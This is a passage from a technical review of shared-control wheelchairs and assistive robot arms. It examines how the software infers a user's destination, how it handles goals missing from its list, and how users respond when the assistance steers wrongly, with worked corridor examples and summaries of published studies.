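motor command = G · (C · software command + (1 − C) · user command)

The score is thus the software's share. A chair that faces the doorway has to come within 0.7 metres of it before that share reaches one half. The factor G, which sets the speed, is the strength of the joystick push multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the push and the path. If the user points 30 degrees left toward A while the path leads 30 degrees right toward B, the chair moves at half the speed the user asked for. If the angle between them is 90 degrees or more, G is zero.

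Taken literally, that last case leaves the chair stuck. It doesn't move, so its position and heading stay the same, and so does the score. The user can get out by reversing, which the controller always permits, and regains normal control once the score drops below 0.2.

The 2008 version handled deviations differently. Until the chair reached the start of the planned path, the user could steer it away with a large opposing push, and the score then fell automatically. After that point the software held the chair to the path, and the user could only change the speed or back out. The path ran for 60 centimetres on each side of the door frame, and the chair moved at no more than 15 centimetres per second. A user who had wanted the other door therefore had to reverse or spend at least eight seconds travelling 1.2 metres through the wrong one.

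In the trials, everyone was trying to reach the door the researchers had named. In 2008, 17 people drove through one doorway with and without assistance. With assistance, they took about twice as long, but more than three quarters of them kept closer to the ideal path. The software generated that path, so this measure favours the assisted runs.

The 2012 study is stronger. In it, 21 participants without impairments drove a lap of an office while pressing buttons in response to flashes on a screen. The narrowest doorway left 10 centimetres of clearance in total. Without assistance, 76% of participants collided at least once, compared with a single collision with assistance, which the researchers traced to a broken castor. The average lap took 32.6 seconds unassisted and 3.7 seconds longer with assistance. In doorways, assistance cut reaction times to the flashes from 706 to 521 milliseconds,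 a sign that driving took less attention, and joystick movements became smoother.

One wheelchair user did the same trial. She has arthritis and complex regional pain syndrome, and uses a powered chair for shopping and longer trips. She had two minor crashes without assistance and none with it. With assistance, her reaction time away from the doorways fell from 1,032 to 541 milliseconds. She also found that the chair sometimes overcompensated when it predicted a collision.

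Neither study included a case where the driver changed their mind or the chair picked the wrong door. The 2012 trials also ran goal prediction and obstacle avoidance together, so the drop in collisions may be due as much to the laser scanner as to the goal prediction.

### Margins and holding times

A chair that steers toward one goal at a time can waver less if it switches only when another goal leads by a set margin. Suppose the corridor chair is steering toward door A at odds of 3 to 1. If it always steers toward the likelier door, one input toward B makes the doors equally likely, and a second puts B ahead by 3 to 1, so the chair switches. If it needs odds of 9 to 1 for B, it switches on the third input, which takes another 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres of travel.

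In return, the chair ignores most of the flicker. If a driver alternates between two pushes right and two pushes left, the odds swing between 3 to 1 for A and 3 to 1 for B. Plain selection then changes the target every 0.6 seconds, while the 9 to 1 rule keeps it at A. The table also gives the chance that slips alone will ever switch the chair to B while the user still wants A. This calculation assumes that slips are independent and makes no allowance for a changed goal.

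| Odds for B needed to switch | Inputs toward B, from 3 to 1 for A | Time | Distance | Chance of a false switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead | 2 | 0.6 s | 0.3 m | 1 in 9 |
| 9 to 1 | 3 | 0.9 s | 0.45 m | 1 in 27 |
| 27 to 1 | 4 | 1.2 s | 0.6 m | 1 in 81 |

The delay grows when the software has more evidence for the earlier goal. After twelve inputs toward A, with a 1% chance of a changed goal at each input, B takes the lead on the fourth input toward it and reaches odds of 9 to 1 on the sixth, 0.6 seconds later. The delay is longer for a driver with tremor. If 45 in 100 of the driver's inputs are toward the intended door and 35 are toward the other, each input favours a door by only 9 to 7. Even with no allowance for a changed goal, it then takes five inputs in a row for B to overcome odds of 3 to 1 for A and take the lead, and fourteen in total to reach 9 to 1. The nine extra inputs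 take 2.7 seconds, during which the chair travels 1.35 metres.

A margin can also be too high to meet. If the software assumes a 10% chance of a changed goal at each input, a rule that requires odds of 20 to 1 would keep the chair on its first choice permanently, because the odds never get that high. A designer has to set the margin and the chance of a changed goal together.

With a minimum holding time, the software keeps each goal it chooses for, say, one second, whatever the user does and whatever the odds. The chair therefore changes its target at most once a second, even if the user model is badly wrong, which a margin cannot guarantee. But a wrong choice lasts the full second, or half a metre at the corridor speed, however clearly the user steers against it.

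Du and colleagues combined the two ideas on their robot arm. A new instruction had to reach a high enough probability and stay stable over several consecutive updates before the arm acted on it.

*A semi-autonomous framework for human-aware and user intention driven wheelchair mobility assistance* (Narayanan, Spalanzani and Babel, 2016) describes software that uses distance to decide when to change goals. It picks a short-term goal a few metres ahead, either a random point roughly where the joystick is pointing or a destination it already knows. It keeps that goal until the chair is within half a metre of it or at least 3 metres away. Since the random point is chosen in the joystick's direction, a replacement tends to lie where the user is already heading, so the switch should cause little jolt.

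Narayanan and colleagues tested their method in simulation with one able-bodied user, whose right turns they artificially weakened to imitate the effects of a stroke. When the goal changed while the software was assisting, the chair's speed and turning rate did not jump suddenly. On a real wheelchair, an able-bodied user with the same artificial weakness followed a corridor past moving people. That run had no preset destinations, so the chair could not waver between two goals. The researchers did not compare the software with and without their holding rule.

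### Slowing down, or waiting for the fork

Slowing down doesn't make the chair more certain of the user's goal, but it shortens the distance the chair travels while undecided. At half speed the corridor chair covers 7.5 centimetres between inputs, so it travels half as far before the third input that the 9 to 1 rule requires. Carlson and Demiris's chair slows in this way when the joystick and the path diverge. The 22 drivers in their 2012 study used this feature on a real wheelchair, but as one part of a complete controller, so the study doesn't show what the slowing achieved by itself.

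The software can also delay the choice. The paths to A and B share the first stretch of corridor, so the chair can drive straight ahead until they split. Belief-weighted averaging starts the same way, but with a delayed choice the software has to pick a door or stop before the wall. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues used a similar principle when it did the steps that many recipes share. No wheelchair study described here tests this approach.

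In the corridor, the chair could drive straight for 1.5 metres before choosing a door. That takes three seconds and gives the software ten more inputs, which would usually be enough to identify the intended door if the driver has a steady hand. But each door then lies 49 degrees off the chair's heading instead of 30, and the sharper turn makes a narrow doorway awkward to enter. If the user holds the joystick straight ahead the whole way, the software gets no evidence for either door. The chair then has to stop in front of the wall or hand over the steering, as the system in *Robot Trajectron V2* does when the user's command and the software's differ by more than a set threshold.

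## When the user's destination is not on the chair's list

A user in the corridor may want neither door. Suppose a noticeboard hangs on the end wall, midway between door A and door B, and the user drives up to read it. The software's list contains only the two doors. Nine of the user's first twelve inputs point to neither door and leave the odds unchanged. The other three, made while straightening the chair, point to B and together multiply its odds by 27, so the belief in B reaches 96%. Under Jain and Argall's rule, that gives the software its maximum 70% share of control. If it commands a right turn of 20 degrees per second while the user steers straight ahead, the chair turns toward door B at 14 degrees per second.

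Three inputs toward B, with no others, would also have produced a belief of 96%. The probabilities of the listed goals have to add up to 1, so they show only how much better one goal explains the steering than the others do. If both doors explain it badly, one can still be much more probable than the other. A bad fit shows up in the total of the probabilities before the software rescales them (the factor η in the Leuven calculation), but rescaling removes that information.

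Allowing for the user to change goals doesn't solve this. While the user drives straight ahead, it lowers the probability of B but raises the probability of A by the same amount, and the user doesn't want A either.

### Where the list comes from

People can enter the destinations by hand. The 2009 simulation by Demeester and colleagues stored 24 fixed positions, and the owner of a Strutt chair saves places one at a time. Such a list contains only the places someone thought to enter, so it fails on a first visit to a friend's house.

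Sensors can find goals as the chair moves. The doorway-detecting program in the simulated test by Argall's laboratory needs no preset list and could in principle work in an unfamiliar building. But it only finds doorways, and people also drive to tables, windows and other people.

A chair can also learn the list from its user's habits. Taha, Valls Miró and Dissanayake, at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed this approach and tested it in simulation in *Wheelchair Driver Assistance and Intention Prediction using POMDPs* (2007). They added runs on a real wheelchair in *POMDP-based Long-term User Intention Prediction for Wheelchair Navigation* (2008). Their fullest account is in *Intention Driven Assistive Wheelchair Navigation*.

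### A wheelchair that learns its user's routine

Taha and colleagues wanted to predict destinations across a whole office or home, such as the bathroom at the far end. They argue that earlier wheelchairs predicted only places close to the chair or relied on the user to select a driving mode.

The researchers drew the map by hand as a network of 49 numbered locations. Destinations can be rooms or open spaces, but not intersections. The software is meant to log where the user goes, and Taha and colleagues suggest that a stay of a few minutes is generally enough to make a place a candidate destination. The log also records the route of each trip and the joystick input at each location along the way. A separate calibration measures how often the user's inputs are wrong. For their test, the researchers assumed error rates from 5% for a pull backwards to 20% for no input.

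The software combines all this in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the chair's location is known, but the user's destination is not. The 49 locations and six destinations make 294 combinations. At each location, the software reads a joystick input, updates the probability of each destination and chooses to go north, south, east or west, or to do nothing. A separate navigation program then drives the chair to the next location and avoids obstacles.

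The software scores the possible moves to work out which choice is best for each belief. In the fullest version, reaching a destination earns 100 points, a stretch of the user's usual route earns up to 10, and every other move loses a point. Finding the choices with the highest expected total took about ten hours on a desktop computer, and this had to be done before the chair could drive.

In one simulated trip, the software started by treating all six destinations as equally likely. The user's first input raised the probability of five of them. A push to the right at a later junction raised the probability of two destinations and lowered that of a third. A few locations further on, the software assigned a very high probability to the correct destination.

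The software reached the intended destination in all 289 test trips, but these were the same simulated trips that the researchers had used to build the model, so the result doesn't show how the model handles an unfamiliar trip. The researchers also describe three runs on a real wheelchair, all with one user and to listed destinations. In two of them, the user gave an input at every location, and the chair would have stopped to wait without one. In the third, the software started from the user's travel history and needed an input only when several likely destinations called for different moves. The user gave two inputs on that trip.

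Taha and colleagues don't describe what the chair does when the user wants to go somewhere new, but it can be inferred from their model. In their example, the user's list contains the kitchen, the bathroom and the TV room. The software starts with a belief of one third in each, so it gives no probability to anywhere else. It judges each input by how often the user made it at that location on past trips, with an allowance for errors. If the user pushes toward a room that no recorded trip has visited, the software can only treat the push as an error, whichever listed destination it considers. Its belief then hardly changes, and the chair continues toward the destination that was already most likely.

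The researchers stress that the user stays in complete control while the chair is moving. But the chair interprets the user's corrections through its intent inference, so they can only shift its belief from one listed destination to another. The model also cannot represent a changed goal, because a move changes the chair's location but never the destination. In the mode that needs an input at every location, the user can at least hold the chair at the next point on the map by giving no input. In the other mode, the chair may treat the lack of input as permission to continue.

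The chair can add a new place to its list once the user has spent a few minutes there. The user first has to get there without the right assistance, and the software then has to solve the enlarged model again. A letterbox or noticeboard may never qualify, because people stop there for only a few seconds. The software had not yet learned from a real person's day, since the training data were simulated and the researchers left automatic monitoring of activities for future work.

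### Adding "none of these" to the list

A designer can add a hypothesis, "none of these", that covers every destination missing from the software's list. Because such a destination could lie in any direction, the user model for this hypothesis assigns a probability of one third to each kind of input: toward A, toward B or toward neither. In the corridor example, "none of these" starts at 10% and each door at 45%. The table compares this with software that has only the two doors on its list. Like all the corridor figures, the table is illustrative, and it assumes the user's goal doesn't change.

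| Inputs so far | Belief in B, doors only | A | B | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input yet | 50% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 3 toward neither door | 50% | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| 5 toward neither door | 50% | 21% | 21% | 59% |
| 9 toward neither door, 3 toward B | 96% | 1% | 21% | 78% |
| 5 toward B | 99.6% | 0.4% | 98% | 1% |

An input that points to neither door has a probability of one third under "none of these" and 0.2 under each door, so every such input makes "none of these" more likely relative to both doors. After the third input, it is slightly more likely than either door. After the fifth, at 1.5 seconds, it is more likely than the two doors combined. The software can then stop steering and leave the user in control until one of the doors becomes the most likely option again. This keeps the chair from turning toward door B on the way to the noticeboard.

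Wrongly favoring "none of these" does little harm. If the user wants A but drives straight ahead for the first 1.5 seconds, "none of these" is the most probable option at 59%, and the software gives no help. After two inputs toward A, A becomes the most probable, so help arrives 0.6 seconds after the user starts to turn.

Earlier evidence for another destination delays "none of these", as it does any other hypothesis. If the user has made twelve inputs toward A and then decides to read the noticeboard, it takes 17 inputs toward neither door for "none of these" to become more probable than A. Those inputs take 5.1 seconds, in which the chair travels 2.55 metres. If the software allows a 1% chance at each input that the user's destination has changed, split equally between the other two hypotheses, it takes eight inputs, or 2.4 seconds and 1.2 metres.

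The "none of these" option doesn't help if the user's real destination, such as a coat rack, is just past door B. The user's inputs look the same as those of someone who wants the door, and after five of them the probability of B rises to 98% and that of "none of these" falls to about 1%. The chair then steers into the doorway. If the user pushes left to stay out of it, the software counts those pushes as inputs toward A, and after six of them A becomes the most likely destination. "None of these" never gets above about 7%. If the user manages to drive straight on past the door, nine inputs toward neither door make "none of these" the most likely, but by then the chair has travelled another 1.35 metres.

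The "none of these" option can take help away from a driver with tremor. If 45 of a driver's 100 inputs point toward the intended door and 35 toward the other, the standard user model lowers the odds of the intended door against "none of these" to about a fifth of their starting value. The software would gradually shift toward "none of these" only because the driver's hand is less steady than the model assumes. With a user model fitted to this driver, the same odds rise about 150-fold, so a designer who adds the option also has to fit the user model to the driver.

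### Less help when no goal fits

The software can also check how well the destination it rates most likely, B, explains the steering. A user who wants B makes, on average, six in ten inputs toward B. On the way to the noticeboard, the user made three of twelve inputs toward B, and someone who wanted B would make three or fewer only about 1.5% of the time. The software could therefore lower its share of the steering, even though it still rates B far more likely than A.

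*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) applies this idea to robots that people operate by remote control. The paper reports that a robot can help with the wrong task even if it scales its help by its confidence in the most likely goal. Its method checks whether any known goal explains the user's input well enough, and scales the help accordingly. This builds on earlier work by Andreea Bobu and colleagues on misspecified hypotheses, cases where none of the robot's possible explanations is right. In that work, a robot learned from a person's demonstrations and corrections only in proportion to how well the features it knew about could explain them.

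When no known goal fits, the robot in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* learns the new one from the way the person operates it. A wheelchair user would drive to the noticeboard once without help, and the chair would then add it to the list. That works for a user who can make the trip alone but finds it tiring. A user who can't get through the doorway unaided can't give the software a trip to learn from, and someone with a strong tremor would give it a poor example.

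The doorway score on Carlson and Demiris's wheelchair also measures fit, but more crudely. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they can all be low at once, and the user steers alone when none exceeds 0.2. But the score depends only on the chair's position and heading. If the user stops at a noticeboard beside a doorway, with the chair 0.8 metres from the doorway and facing 20 degrees away from it, the doorway scores 0.36 and the chair starts to help the user through.

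Another approach is to return control to the user when their command and the software's differ by more than a set amount. *Robot Trajectron V2* attributes this rule to earlier systems, including the 2008 wheelchair framework of Demeester and colleagues. It objects that a large disagreement doesn't prove the user meant the command, since a spasm can also cause one. It also objects that there is no theoretical basis for choosing the threshold. The rule does have an advantage for unlisted destinations, because it doesn't require the software to know where the user is going.

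### Paths in place of places

Software that chooses among short paths around the chair doesn't need to identify a destination. The path to the noticeboard is the one that leads straight ahead. Hüntemann and colleagues used 144 such paths as candidates, and Narayanan and colleagues placed a short-term goal a few metres away, roughly where the joystick was pointing. The software can also handle the coat rack past door B, as long as one path leads into the doorway and another leads past it. The two paths look alike until they separate, and after that the user's steering is evidence for the right one.

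Having many similar candidates creates a problem for arbitration. Suppose one candidate path runs straight ahead and another 10 degrees to the right, and the user's inputs fit both about equally well, so each has a probability of nearly one half. Jain and Argall's rule would treat this as a near tie and give no help, although the two paths differ very little for the next metre. A designer could add up the probabilities of neighbouring paths before deciding how much to help. The designer also has to include stopping and reversing among the candidates, or the list will again lack things that users do.

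The larger drawback is that this help covers only the next few metres. It keeps the chair off the door frame, but the user still has to steer at every junction on the way to the bathroom. Taha and colleagues built their system to remove that work. Drivers who tire quickly may gain more from a list of six destinations that covers most of their day than from paths that cover every place nearby.

The wheelchair evidence for both methods is thin. Hüntemann and colleagues measured how well their model recognises one driver's plans, but not how the chair behaves when it assists. Narayanan and colleagues' method steered a real wheelchair, but with only one able-bodied user.

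### Goals that an AI model proposes

Software can extend the list while the user works instead of fixing it in advance. Fu and colleagues do this on a robot arm with a particle filter, a method that tracks a changing set of guesses, each with its own probability. A large language model receives a description of the scene and the recent history, and proposes things the user might want, such as opening the oven. Once the user opens the oven, the next set of guesses may include putting food in it.

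The software decides how many goals to keep by counting repeats. It asks the model for many proposals at once, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and goes through them until

1 − (goals proposed only once) / (proposals so far) ≥ 0.95

After 40 proposals, for instance, the software can stop if at most two goals have come up only once. It then drops those goals. This keeps the list short but removes unusual goals, and the user may want one of them.

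The probabilities of the goals on the current list add up to 1 even when the user's destination is missing from it. Fu and colleagues therefore add a check that returns full control to the user if the joystick points more than 90 degrees away from the motion for every goal. The system also reports the failure to the language model, so the next set of proposals can be different. The check only catches large disagreements. If the corridor's doors are 30 degrees to the left and right, a push straight ahead toward the noticeboard is only 30 degrees from each, so the check doesn't return control. The user would have to point the joystick more than 120 degrees away from straight ahead, which means backwards.

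The software's small share of control limits the damage when the check fails. The arm helps only when the belief in a goal exceeds 80%, and then the software's share is 10%. In the corridor, if the user steered straight ahead while the software commanded a right turn of 20 degrees per second, that share would turn the chair right at 2 degrees per second, compared with 14 under Jain and Argall's maximum share.

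Fu and colleagues tested the system with 12 people from a university campus, who carried out tabletop tasks with a joystick. The system matched direct control in success and completion time, and people spent less time operating the joystick. Eleven of the twelve preferred it to the three alternatives. One of those, CASPER, also uses an AI model to guess goals, but it settles on a single guess and carries out the task automatically. Participants complained that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". When the new system had no stored skills for a task, users had to do the whole task by hand the first time, and the system helped on the second and third attempts.

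None of this has run on a wheelchair. A chair would need a camera and software that recognises a noticeboard as a place someone might visit. The study did not need such software, because the researchers put printed markers on the objects to keep recognition errors from affecting the comparison.

### Letting the user say the goal

The user can also tell the robot aloud what to do. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. For example, the user tells the arm to put the grape in the drawer, and it starts the task. When the arm is about to grasp or release something, the system prompts the user to take over with the joystick, and the user can also step in at any other time. During these corrections, the software combines the joystick command with the movements that the model predicts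 as likely.

Seventeen able-bodied novices used the arm for a five-part task, rearranging objects on a table. With spoken instructions and joystick corrections, they completed 91.3% of the parts on average, against 96.3% with the joystick alone. The model acting on speech alone completed 13.7%. Assistance was slightly slower than the joystick, at 324.5 seconds against 305.9, but people gave input for only 56.5% of the time. They rated the mental and physical effort lower with assistance, but they trusted the assisted arm less than direct control and were less inclined to say that it did what they wanted.

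Speech removes the need for a list, but the software can still misinterpret a request. In one run, a user opened the drawer and asked the arm to put the grape inside, but the arm stayed at the drawer until the user pulled it back with the joystick. Song and colleagues warn that local corrections can't reliably fix severe errors, such as the arm heading for the wrong part of the scene. Their method also assumes that the user's corrections resemble movements the model would make. If they don't, the user's input and the model's movements can conflict, and the researchers suggest that a later version should detect this and give the user full control.

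A wheelchair version would suit someone who speaks clearly but finds steering hard. It would not help a user whose condition also affects speech, and even someone who speaks clearly may not want to say aloud each time they want to stop at a noticeboard. Song and colleagues plan to include wheelchair users and people with motor impairments in future studies.

### Learned controllers

*Robot Trajectron V2* describes a controller that predicts a range of likely next movements from the robot's recent path and a map of the surroundings, then adjusts that prediction toward the user's current command. It does not keep a running estimate of which named goal the user wants. The researchers trained it on 900,000 simulated trips in which a planning program drove a virtual robot around obstacles.

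The controller does have a goal list, though, because one layer of its map marks potential goals. During training it earned a reward for reaching any marked goal and a penalty for hitting an obstacle, so it has practised reaching only the marked places. According to the researchers, it gives little help when the robot is far from goals and obstacles, and more when the robot is about to hit something or reach the predicted goal. A user heading for an unmarked spot in the middle of a room might hardly notice the controller, but it could strongly resist a user heading for an unmarked spot beside a marked doorway.

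In a simulation with 26 novices using a keyboard, the controller reached the right target in 97.3% of trials without a collision, compared with 94.6% when people drove unaided. In the other 2.7%, the user didn't reach the target within 100 key presses. In some of these trials, the controller had become overconfident about a wrong goal and kept the robot close to it. The researchers blame the training data, which came from the planning program and lacked some movements that people make. They suggest training on each user's own driving, but say that collecting enough of it is expensive and often infeasible.

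The same experiment included a system that infers the goal by the method of Javdani and colleagues and adds a separate rule for avoiding obstacles. When the true target lay behind another goal on the list, the system identified the nearer goal as the destination as the robot passed through it, and pulled the robot back, so the robot swung back and forth. This is a milder form of the coat rack problem, because the true target was on the list.

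The researchers also tested the learned controller with monkeys that steered a virtual robot through brain implants. With a fixed target and an obstacle in the way, two monkeys succeeded in 71.5% of assisted trials and 42.0% of unassisted ones. In another experiment, the target jumped to a different marked goal partway through. One monkey reached the new target in 67.4% of assisted trials and 79.7% of unassisted ones, because the controller had often already assigned a high probability to the first target and overrode late attempts to turn. The experiments were run in simulation and the true target was always one of the marked goals, so they don't show how the controller would respond to a user who wants to go somewhere that is missing from its map.

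## What users do when the chair heads for the wrong place

A driver can respond in several ways when the chair turns toward the wrong door, but the software learns only from responses made through the control. Suppose the user in the corridor example wants door A, on the left. The software favours door B, turns the chair right at 20 degrees per second and has 70% of the steering.

| Response | What the software receives | Effect in the corridor |
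|---|---|---|
| Steering the other way | Inputs to the left | Each one triples the odds of A and weakens the right turn |
| Pushing harder | Larger inputs to the left | The right turn weakens further, but a hard push counts no more toward A than a light one |
| Letting go | No command | The odds stay the same and the chair keeps turning right |
| Stopping and restarting | A gap, then new inputs | Most of the old evidence for B still counts when the chair sets off again |
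| Exaggerating | A wide swing left, then a correction to the right | The swing counts for A and the correction counts for B |
| Giving in | Inputs to the right, or none | Each input to the right triples the odds of B |
| Switching the help off | A button press | The user steers alone |

How much a user can correct the turn by pushing harder depends on their hand. The software adds a right turn of 14 degrees per second, and the chair applies only 30% of the user's own command. To cancel the turn, the user has to command about 47 degrees per second to the left. A user who can manage only 30 still turns right at 5 degrees per second.

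In a plain weighted average, letting go of the joystick leaves only the software's command, even though it feels like the cautious choice. The corridor chair would roll on at 0.35 metres per second, still turning right at 14 degrees per second. On Carlson and Demiris's 2012 chair, the strength of the joystick push set the speed, so letting go stopped it. A driver who changes chairs therefore has to learn whether letting go will stop the new one.

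Exaggerated steering can lower the odds the software gives to the driver's intended destination. Suppose a driver needs four inputs to the left to line up with door A but makes six, to signal the goal more clearly, and then two to the right to straighten up. If the software assumes the goal never changes, the extra inputs cancel, and the odds of A are the same as after four left inputs. If it allows a 1% chance that the goal changes at each input, the odds of A go from even to about 6 to 1, compared with 58 to 1 if the driver had made four left inputs and stopped.

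### A hidden operator in place of the software

Researchers in Canada have watched people respond to a chair that overrules them without first building the software. Mitchell, Viswanathan and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Shared Control Policies for Safe Wheelchair Navigation of Elderly Adults*. Their earlier chair, NOAH, blocked movement toward any obstacle its camera detected. Six care-home residents aged 66 to 97 tried it. All had fewer frontal collisions, but the stops frustrated them. The more anxious or confused participants wanted to keep more direct control, which the researchers had not expected. Users did not try the prototype until it worked, so their opinions came too late to shape it.

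In *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016) had a person play the part of the software, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The ten participants were aged 62 to 98, lived in three care homes in British Columbia, and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Three already drove powered chairs. The other seven used manual chairs, and five of them had been refused a powered chair because they could not drive it safely. An operator stood nearby with a wireless game controller that could override the participant's joystick. The researchers explained this before every session, but several participants talked as if the chair were acting on its own.

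The operator imitated three kinds of help:

- In basic safety mode, the chair slowed within 0.6 metres of an obstacle and stopped within 0.3 metres. The participant then had to find a way round.
- In steering correction mode, the chair steered away from an obstacle at 0.3 metres without stopping. A recorded voice also gave directions, such as "Turn right", when the participant left the route.
- In automatic mode, the chair did the whole task. The participant could only stop it, by pulling back on the joystick or telling the researcher.

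Each participant drove five scenarios, including a hallway, an elevator and parking under a table, three times in each mode, for a total of 45 runs.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the operator corrected the steering by taking full control when an obstacle was 0.3 metres away and keeping it until the obstacle was about 0.6 metres away. During the correction, the participant's joystick vibrated and had no effect. In their preliminary findings, participants had difficulty resuming control afterwards.

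In *Analyzing Drivers' Affect for the Design of Intelligent Wheelchairs for Older Adults*, Foley, Viswanathan and colleagues (2016) coded the ten participants' visible emotional reactions from video. They treated discomfort as a sign that a participant felt unsafe, and conflict as a sign that the chair's behaviour did not match the participant's expectations. Conflict in this sense is broader than goal conflict, because a chair heading for the right place can still cause it by stopping in front of a cardboard box.

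Viswanathan and colleagues found fewer instances of conflict the more the operator intervened. Discomfort was generally low, except in one combination of scenario and mode, in which participants feared injury. This was probably table parking in automatic mode, where participants waved their hands, shouted "stop!" and reached out to tap the table as the chair crept toward it. A chair that took input only from its joystick would not have detected any of these reactions.

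### Why conflict fell as the operator did more

People may object less to a chair that takes more control only when it is heading to the right place. Before each run in this study, a researcher told the participant where to drive, and the study assumed that the "system" had the same destination. Extra intervention therefore brought the participant closer to the agreed place. When a chair has guessed the wrong door, extra intervention takes its user further from the right one, and conflict would more likely rise.

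The three modes also differed in the kind of help they gave, not only the amount. Basic safety mode, which intervened least, mostly just stopped the chair. One participant complained that it "stopped a lot" and left him to find free space by trial and error, and another said "it takes hours to get in here". If each stop could produce a conflict, the mode with the most stops would have the most conflict, whatever participants thought about sharing control. Steering correction kept the chair moving. Participants ranked the modes at the end of each scenario, and of the 50 rankings, 28 put steering correction above basic safety and nine put it below.

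In automatic mode, the joystick no longer steered, so participants could not steer against the chair, and one woman often fell asleep during the runs. This mode may have produced fewer signs of conflict partly because participants had stopped driving. The rankings somewhat support this explanation. If participants had mainly wanted to avoid conflict, they should have preferred automatic mode, but they placed steering correction above it in 26 rankings and below it in 17. Every participant said at some point that they would rather drive than be driven.

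Practice is a weaker explanation because the researchers randomised the order of the modes in each scenario, so automatic mode did not systematically come last, when participants were most used to the chair. The operator's skill matters more because a person who can see the whole room and steers almost perfectly makes few of the mistakes real software would make. The result may therefore not carry over to a chair that relies on its own sensors.

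The study came closest to a goal conflict when the voice directions sent a man with impaired vision a way he did not want to go. He became confused or frustrated, and later explained that "sometimes I would like to go my own way". A woman with poor judgment of her surroundings, by her own account, wanted the chair to follow her wishes "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it hurt nobody. Another participant liked automatic mode in the hallway but said it would have to let him change his mind about the destination. The study had no runs in which the operator aimed for a different destination from the participant's, so none of them had to resist a chair that was steering to the wrong room.

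### Steering against help that is wrong on purpose

*Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) describes a test with a robot arm whose software always inferred the wrong goal. Thirty people in a public walkway, most of them students, used a joystick to pick up one of two cups filled with candy. The software steered the arm toward whichever of three candidate goals it inferred, but these were arbitrary points around the edge of the workspace, and the cups stood inside the triangle they formed.

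With the steering split equally, participants grasped a cup in 42 of 120 attempts, or 35%. The researchers then adjusted the difficulty to each person's results. The 16 who had succeeded at most once got 80% of the steering and an arm that moved at half speed, and they succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The nine who had succeeded twice kept the same setting and succeeded in 16 of 36 attempts. The five best participants got only 20% of the steering and a faster arm, and they succeeded in half of their 20 attempts.

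So people can get where they want even when the help is always wrong, but it is hard work unless they have most of the control. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement at 80% came from the larger share of control and how much from the slower arm, because both changed together. It also had no attempts without the false help, so it doesn't show how much the interference hindered people. Participants weren't riding on the arm, as they would in a wheelchair, so a failed attempt only meant an empty gripper.

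Some participants improved with practice. Across the later attempts in each half of the session, 13 had one more success than in the earlier attempts, 13 had the same number and four had one fewer. Some participants first moved the joystick to see how the arm responded, and others steadied the arm above a cup before lowering it.

The bubble-popping study shows in more detail what people do when the help works. Its 24 participants played the game with full control, with control split equally between them and the software, and with software that did all the moving and used their key presses only to guess which bubble they wanted. The game was deliberately too fast to control well by hand, and scores rose with each increase in assistance. Participants also described their strategies, and two researchers sorted the answers into themes. An answer could fall under more than one theme.

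| Strategy described (out of 24 people) | Full control | Equal split | Software moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active control | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Random input | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimal input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The key presses matched the descriptions. Participants changed direction less when they shared control equally with the software than when they had full control, and least when the software did all the moving. Several noticed that aiming roughly at a cluster of bubbles was enough, because the software handled the fine positioning.

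### Why the user model stops fitting

The corridor's user model, like most, relies on what Aronson and Short call the stationarity assumption, that people steer the same way with and without help. A real driver who wants door A might aim hardly any inputs at it while the chair is already turning that way, but nine in ten once the chair turns toward B. An exploratory wiggle, like those some participants tried on the arm, has nothing to do with either door, but the software counts each sideways push as evidence for one of them.

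Following the robot does the most damage. Suppose the software favours B at 3 to 1 while the user wants A, and the user goes along with the chair for four inputs, expecting it to correct itself. Those inputs raise the odds to 243 to 1. If the software assumes the user's goal cannot change, the user then has to make six inputs to the left before A leads, which takes 1.8 seconds and 0.9 metres. A user who had objected at once would have needed two. Following the software was a good strategy in the bubble game because every bubble was worth the same, but it is a poor one for a wheelchair user who wants a particular door.

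A designer could repair the model by including the chair's own motion. The model might assume that a driver who agrees with a turn makes no correction in eight cycles out of ten, and that a driver who disagrees makes none in two out of ten. Each cycle without a correction would then be four-to-one evidence that the chair is going the right way. These numbers are illustrative. Estimating real ones would take a lot of data, because the designer needs recordings of each driver both agreeing and disagreeing with the chair. The recordings would also go out of date as the driver learned how the chair behaves. The control-theoretic analysis by Aronson and Short avoids this problem by making no assumptions about how the user behaves.

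### Help that the drivers did not need

Researchers can estimate how often a chair would provoke its user by recording people driving without help and calculating afterwards when the software would have stepped in. Zolotas and Demiris (2021), in *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference*, did this with eight healthy people aged 25 to 33 who had driven a robotic wheelchair before. They steered by joystick through three mapped spaces, following arrows on a screen, and none of them hit anything. The researchers took this to mean that the drivers never needed help, so they counted every intervention the software would have made as wrong.

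The controller has to predict where the chair will go next, and the researchers compared three ways of doing this. The simplest assumes that the chair keeps its present speed and turning rate. The other two are neural networks trained on two-second stretches of joystick commands and laser distances from the recordings. One of them, which Zolotas and Demiris developed, also sorts these stretches into groups that were not defined in advance. Several of the groups matched recognisable manoeuvres, such as reversing or turning on the spot.

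The constant-speed prediction would have caused significantly more wrong interventions than either network in all three spaces. This makes sense in a tight room, where a driver may approach a wall intending to turn at the last moment, and a constant-speed prediction would show a collision. The grouping network did significantly better than the other network in only one space, so the groups added little to the gain from learning how people drive.

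The estimate has two weaknesses as a measure of how often the user and the chair disagree about the destination. First, it counts every unneeded intervention, even one that only slows the chair near a wall. Second, it comes from recordings of people driving a chair that never intervened. If the controller had been on, its first wrong intervention would have changed what the driver did next. The driver might have steered against it and triggered a second one, or rested a hand on the joystick. The estimate is therefore a fair prediction only of the first intervention in each run, and the real rate could be higher or lower.

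The drivers were also about as capable as wheelchair drivers get, so the researchers could assume that every intervention was wrong. With drivers who sometimes collide, somebody would have had to judge each intervention.

### Drivers who cannot push back

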